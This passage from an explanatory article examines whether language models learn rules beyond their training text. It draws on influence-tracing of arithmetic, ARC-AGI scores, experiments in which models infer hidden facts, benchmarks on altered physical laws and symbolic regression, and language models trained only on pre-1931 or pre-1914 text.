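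For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55 percent of the time for the smaller model and 30 percent of the time for the larger one. For calculations, it appeared 7.4 percent of the time for the smaller model and never for the larger one, even when the researchers counted answers to separate steps in different documents. The sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but in less influential documents.

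The documents that influenced the models' calculations often showed how to do them. For the larger model, the top 100 documents for each of the 20 slope questions included a formula or program for finding a slope. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. This pattern was mostly absent for questions that looked similar but required no calculation, so a shared format is unlikely to explain it.

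This is good evidence that the models did not look up memorised answers to these questions. It is weaker evidence that they learned a compact rule, because examples with other numbers could also teach a collection of heuristics, like those researchers have found in models doing addition. The sample also covered only a small part of the training text and may have missed the most important documents, though Ruis and colleagues argue that this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They do not claim that models never retrieve memorised answers.

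### Puzzles with new rules

Altering a familiar task still leaves much of it familiar. The ARC-AGI tests are meant to go further by using rules the solver has not met before. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. For example, the change might be to move every shape towards the nearest wall.

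Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0 percent in May 2025 to 92.5 percent in July 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small interactive environments without instructions, where the solver must discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. The best score among leading models was 0.50 percent at release. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September.

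These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can apply only the rules they have often seen in text. Guessing can't produce such scores on ARC-AGI-2, because a ten-by-ten grid with ten possible colours has 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers. But a new rule may combine familiar parts, such as symmetry, counting and movement. Developers can also train their models on similar puzzles, and the scores alone don't show how much of the improvement came from that training.

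The score also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the environment. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9 percent on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context. Much of the remaining difficulty on the standard harness therefore probably came from keeping track of earlier observations rather than finding the rules. Similarly, in the cellular automaton experiment, the same weights did far better when the network predicted the frames in order.

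### What did next-token training contribute?

We can't tell from any of these scores what next-token training achieves alone, because the leading systems have also had later training. That training may have taught them new procedures, or it may have made procedures they had already learned from text more reliable. Either would raise the scores in the same way, so the scores can't be used to tell which happened.

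When a model reasons at length in writing, it can store intermediate results, such as the carry in addition. It can also test a rule on an example and try another if the first fails. It may therefore solve a puzzle that the same network could not solve in a single step. That success depends on both the network and the written work, just as a person's long division depends partly on the paper.

The failures are no easier to interpret, because GPT-4, o1 and the three models that predicted forces all had further training after next-token training, which might have weakened some abilities while improving others. Ruis and colleagues traced influence only to the text used for next-token training, but they used fine-tuned models to produce the answers and assumed they could ignore the effect of fine-tuning.

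A better test would compare a model before and after its later training, on the same new puzzles and with many attempts at each. If the earlier version solves a puzzle with probability p per attempt, it will solve it at least once in k independent attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.01 and k = 300, this is about 95 percent. If the later version solves the same puzzle on its first attempt 90 percent of the time, later training has probably made an existing ability more reliable. If the earlier version instead fails thousands of times, later training has more likely added something new. The test requires puzzles with so many possible answers that a lucky guess is unlikely, and access to the earlier version, which companies often don't release for their leading systems.

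## Can a language model find a law that its training text does not state?

Scientific laws are rarely as easy to find as the rule of an ARC puzzle, which a solver can work out from a few examples placed side by side. The evidence for a law may be scattered across thousands of documents, it may not exist until someone runs the right experiment, or it may make sense only through concepts that nobody has invented yet. Language models have had some success at gathering scattered evidence and at finding laws by experiment. There is still no convincing test of whether they could invent a new theory.

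### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about five unnamed cities. Each statement gave the distance or direction between one of these cities and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. No single statement identifies the city. Its distance from Sydney places it on a circle around Sydney. Its distance from a second known city usually narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third distance usually decides between them. But the model never received these statements in the same input.

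After the fine-tuning, the researchers asked which city the code number stood for, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. The models named the right city 56 percent of the time. They could also use the answer when asked about typical food, giving the right option an average probability of 57 percent when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

In another experiment, the hidden facts were 19 arithmetic functions, such as x + 14 and x/3 rounded down, each with a random six-letter name. About half of the training examples gave one input and its output, and the rest combined functions from a set of 8 of them, for example by adding two together. The fine-tuned models could write a correct Python definition for most of the simple functions and could work backwards from outputs to inputs. They had more trouble with functions that both multiply and add, and they were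 only slightly better than the baseline at applying one function to the result of another.

The models could have predicted outputs without learning a rule. The inputs ran from −99 to 98 and each pair came up about 13 times, so a table of 198 entries per function would have been enough. A model with only a table would have to recall many entries and find the pattern when asked about the function. Treutlein's team tested something similar by putting up to 200 training examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not been fine-tuned. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks. The researchers infer that the fine-tuned models probably learned the hidden facts during fine-tuning, though reading examples in a prompt isn't quite the same as recalling them from the weights.

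Models that predicted the training data well could not always state the rule. In one task, each document used one of two functions without naming it. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly but did poorly, though better than the baseline, at picking the two functions from a list of five. Similarly, the city models' distances to faraway cities were off by 283 kilometres on average, but they did worse on cities less than 2,000 kilometres away. The researchers suspect that the models had trouble giving distances shorter than those in the training examples. A person who had worked out that the city was Paris could avoid this problem by looking up the distance to London.

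GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. On three of these, it was no better at predicting the training data, so its advantage was in using the hidden fact. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a related effect. Models fine-tuned on examples of risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking, although no training example described them that way.

These experiments show that a model can learn something that no training document states, but not that it can learn a new law. Earlier training had already covered Paris and x + 14, so fine-tuning may only have attached a new name to something the model already represented.

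### Physics with altered laws

Known laws make poor tests of discovery because a model can recite them. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by altering laws from 12 areas of physics, for example by changing a square to a cube or a sum to a product. The model chooses the inputs for each experiment, receives measurements from a simulator, and finally submits a formula.

Suppose the hidden law of gravitation is F = Km₁m₂/r³. Under Newton's law, doubling the distance would cut the force to a quarter, but in the simulator it cuts the force to an eighth. If the force varies as an inverse power of the distance, that power must be log₂ 8 = 3. Doubling each mass in turn doubles the force, so the force is proportional to both. Four measurements are enough to find this formula and its constant, though a careful experimenter would take a few more to check that the same power holds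 at other distances.

The benchmark makes the task harder by changing a law in several places, or by hiding it in a system of other equations so that the model sees only an indirect result. Combining these options gives 324 tasks. According to Papernotes' *NewtonBench*, a summary of the study, GPT-5 found the right formula in 75.9 percent of them, but only 40.3 percent of those that combined the most altered laws with the most complex systems. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, found it in 5.8 percent of all tasks.

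The newest scores come from *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested three lighter models. The results therefore don't show what the leading systems of 2026 can do. The best model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, found 66.5 percent of the laws. The table gives its percentage of correct formulas by difficulty.

| Change to the law | Law on its own | In a simple system | In a complex system |
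|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94.4 | 94.4 | 76.4 |
| Medium | 90.3 | 81.9 | 52.8 |
| Hard | 56.9 | 38.9 | 12.5 |

Recall can't explain the high scores in the top row, because the altered laws are not the ones in physics textbooks. The drop towards the bottom right suggests that the model could test small changes to a known law but had trouble separating a heavily altered law from the equations around it.

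Some of the failures come from poor scientific method. Yu and colleagues classified the errors that another of the models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, made across 243 attempts. In 25.1 percent of attempts it made claims that its own data did not support, and in 15.7 percent it kept a hypothesis after identifying evidence against it. The researchers added software that made the model list its hypotheses, the evidence for and against each, and the questions still open. This raised its score from 46.6 to 60.9 percent. The model's weights were the same, so part of its difficulty came from how it managed the investigation.

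Zheng and colleagues found that letting the more capable models write and run code could lower their scores, because the models stopped exploring too early and settled for a formula that fitted well enough. The models were also very sensitive to noise. Papernotes reports that a noise level of 0.0001 lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 percent. If that level is a fraction of each measurement, it would shift the ratio of 8 in the gravity example by only about 0.001, far too little to mistake a cube for a square. The models may have recognised the right formula by its exact agreement with the data, which real measurements never provide.

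### Worlds with something missing from view

In NewtonBench, the model knows which quantities it can vary, but scientists sometimes make discoveries by assuming that something nobody has observed exists. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846 using calculations that assumed an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off its predicted path.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann and Smith, 2026) tests language models on 22 simulated worlds in which, for example, gravity falls off in an unusual way, forces change over time, or invisible particles pull on the visible ones. A model proposes several rounds of experiments, receives the paths of the particles, and must submit an explanation and a program that predicts the motion. The strongest of eleven leading models passed only half of the worlds, and the models consistently failed on those where they had to uncover a hidden structure.

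*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) tests models in simulated rooms that they can explore freely. The first room follows ordinary physics and contains three movable balls and a grey tile that doesn't affect their motion. Each of the next 14 rooms changes one physical law. The makers of an ARC puzzle choose examples that reveal the rule, but a model exploring one of these changed rooms has to decide which observations would reveal the change.

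### A close fit with the wrong formula

In the orbit experiments, symbolic regression returned strange formulas because the transformer's predicted forces were wrong. A search can also return the wrong formula from accurate data. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 239 problems. In each one, a language model repeatedly proposes formulas and receives feedback on how well they fit a table of numbers.

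In 111 of the problems, the law is a known one in an unusual form. The average energy of a driven oscillator, for instance, is

E = ¼mx²(ω² + ω₀²),

where m is the mass, x the amplitude, ω the driving frequency and ω₀ the natural frequency. The benchmark asks for the mass instead of the energy. Someone who remembers the law needs one line of algebra to get m = 4E/(x²(ω² + ω₀²)). Yet the best combination of model and search method solved only 31.5 percent of these problems. Success was lower than on the original textbook equations even when the formulas were equally complicated, which suggests that the systems had partly recalled the originals.

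The other 128 problems add an invented term to a familiar equation from chemistry, biology, physics or materials science. The best scores ranged from 9.9 percent in physics to 28.1 percent in materials science. In materials science, one system's formulas came within 10 percent of the true value at every test point in 88 percent of the problems, but only 20 percent of its formulas had the right form. Its other accurate formulas described patterns that held within the range of the test. All the methods made larger errors on data outside that range, though those that found more of the right formulas tended to predict better there. The three language models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

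### Could a model trained up to 1911 find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. He asks whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could independently discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*).

Much of the evidence was available by then. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and careful experiments had shown that bodies of different materials fall at the same rate. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's elliptical orbit turns about 43 arcseconds (0.012 degrees) more per century than Newton's theory could explain.

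The astronomer Asaph Hall had already pointed out in 1894 that Mercury's orbit would turn by the observed amount if gravity fell with the distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. If the power is 2 + δ, a nearly circular orbit turns by an extra angle of about πδ on each revolution, whatever the orbit's size. Hall chose δ to match Mercury. The same δ would turn the Moon's orbit by about 138 extra arcseconds per century, and by 1903 Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled that out.

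In general relativity, the extra angle per revolution is

6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²)),

where M is the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a the average of the planet's greatest and least distances from the Sun, and e a measure of the orbit's elongation. For Mercury this gives 43 arcseconds per century without any constant chosen to fit the orbit. The theory also predicts how much starlight bends near the Sun, a question on which Hall's formula is silent.

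Like Hall's law, many of the altered laws in NewtonBench change a power or an operation but keep the familiar quantities. A model that solves them could plausibly find Hall's formula from a table of Mercury's positions, but this would not show that it could take the larger step Hassabis asks about, which is to replace a force with the curvature of space and time.

### Models trained on old text

To answer the question, researchers need a model that has learned from old text alone. They can't just tell a current model to forget everything after 1911. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) explains that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge.

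Levine's team trained Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. This cutoff is too late for Hassabis's test, because newspapers had reported widely on general relativity after the 1919 eclipse. The team suggests testing such models on later ideas, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

They have tried a smaller version of this by testing whether models trained on pre-1931 text can learn to program from a few examples in the prompt. The models had 100 attempts at each problem in a standard test of Python, a language invented decades after their cutoff. They solved far fewer problems than models trained on the modern web, though they improved slowly with scale. Every correct program was one simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting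 each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some grasp of inverse operations, but inventing the idea of a computer would be much harder.

TypewriterLM, the model in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the right date. It has 7.24 billion weights and learned from 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. Nearly all of the text comes from library books, and only 0.13 percent comes from a collection of Royal Society papers. The text is in English, while Einstein published his main papers in German. A model could therefore miss much of what Einstein had to work with, even if its cutoff were exactly right.

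Size is an even bigger obstacle. Luo and colleagues compared several historical models on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult multiple-choice school science questions unrelated to the ARC grid puzzles. Guessing on four-option questions would score about 25 percent. GPT-1900, which has 3.29 billion weights and was trained on text up to 1900, scored 23.9 percent. TypewriterLM scored 27.9 percent and Talkie 35.6 percent, compared with 51.6 percent for Qwen3-4B, a small modern model. The modern language and ideas in the questions put the historical models at a disadvantage. Even so, if a model can barely answer school science questions, its failure to find general relativity is almost no evidence about what next-token training can achieve.

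Larger historical models are possible, but the supply of text limits them. Levine and colleagues estimate that, with their 1930 cutoff, they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. An earlier cutoff would leave less text. Even if a larger model with a 1911 cutoff failed to find general relativity, the failure would be hard to interpret, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find it.

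A success would raise the opposite problem, since the model might have read the answer. An earlier version of Talkie had learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, and the current one has learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Such facts can enter the training text through a modern introduction to an old book or a document with the wrong date. They can also enter through later training. Levine's team used Claude to judge Talkie's answers and to generate conversations for it, and they acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour. Luo's team tried to keep modern knowledge out of fine-tuning by allowing the answers to contain only words from the historical source passage and a short list of common words.

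The questioner can also give away the hardest part of the answer by asking whether gravity might be a property of space. In a fair test, researchers would give the model the observations known in 1911, including many that turned out not to matter, and have it identify which ones needed a new theory. They would then have to check whether its proposal predicts effects that were not in the prompt, such as the bending of starlight, or was only adjusted to fit Mercury's orbit, as Hall's was.

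### A new formula in physics

Current models can also contribute to research on unsolved problems, whose answers can't have leaked into the training data. In early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 simplified a set of complicated expressions in theoretical physics and conjectured a single formula for them. Anthropic (2026), a competitor of OpenAI, called this useful pattern recognition but noted that human physicists had identified the problem and the conditions in which to study it. Hassabis's test would require a model to do much of the work of both finding the question and finding the formula.
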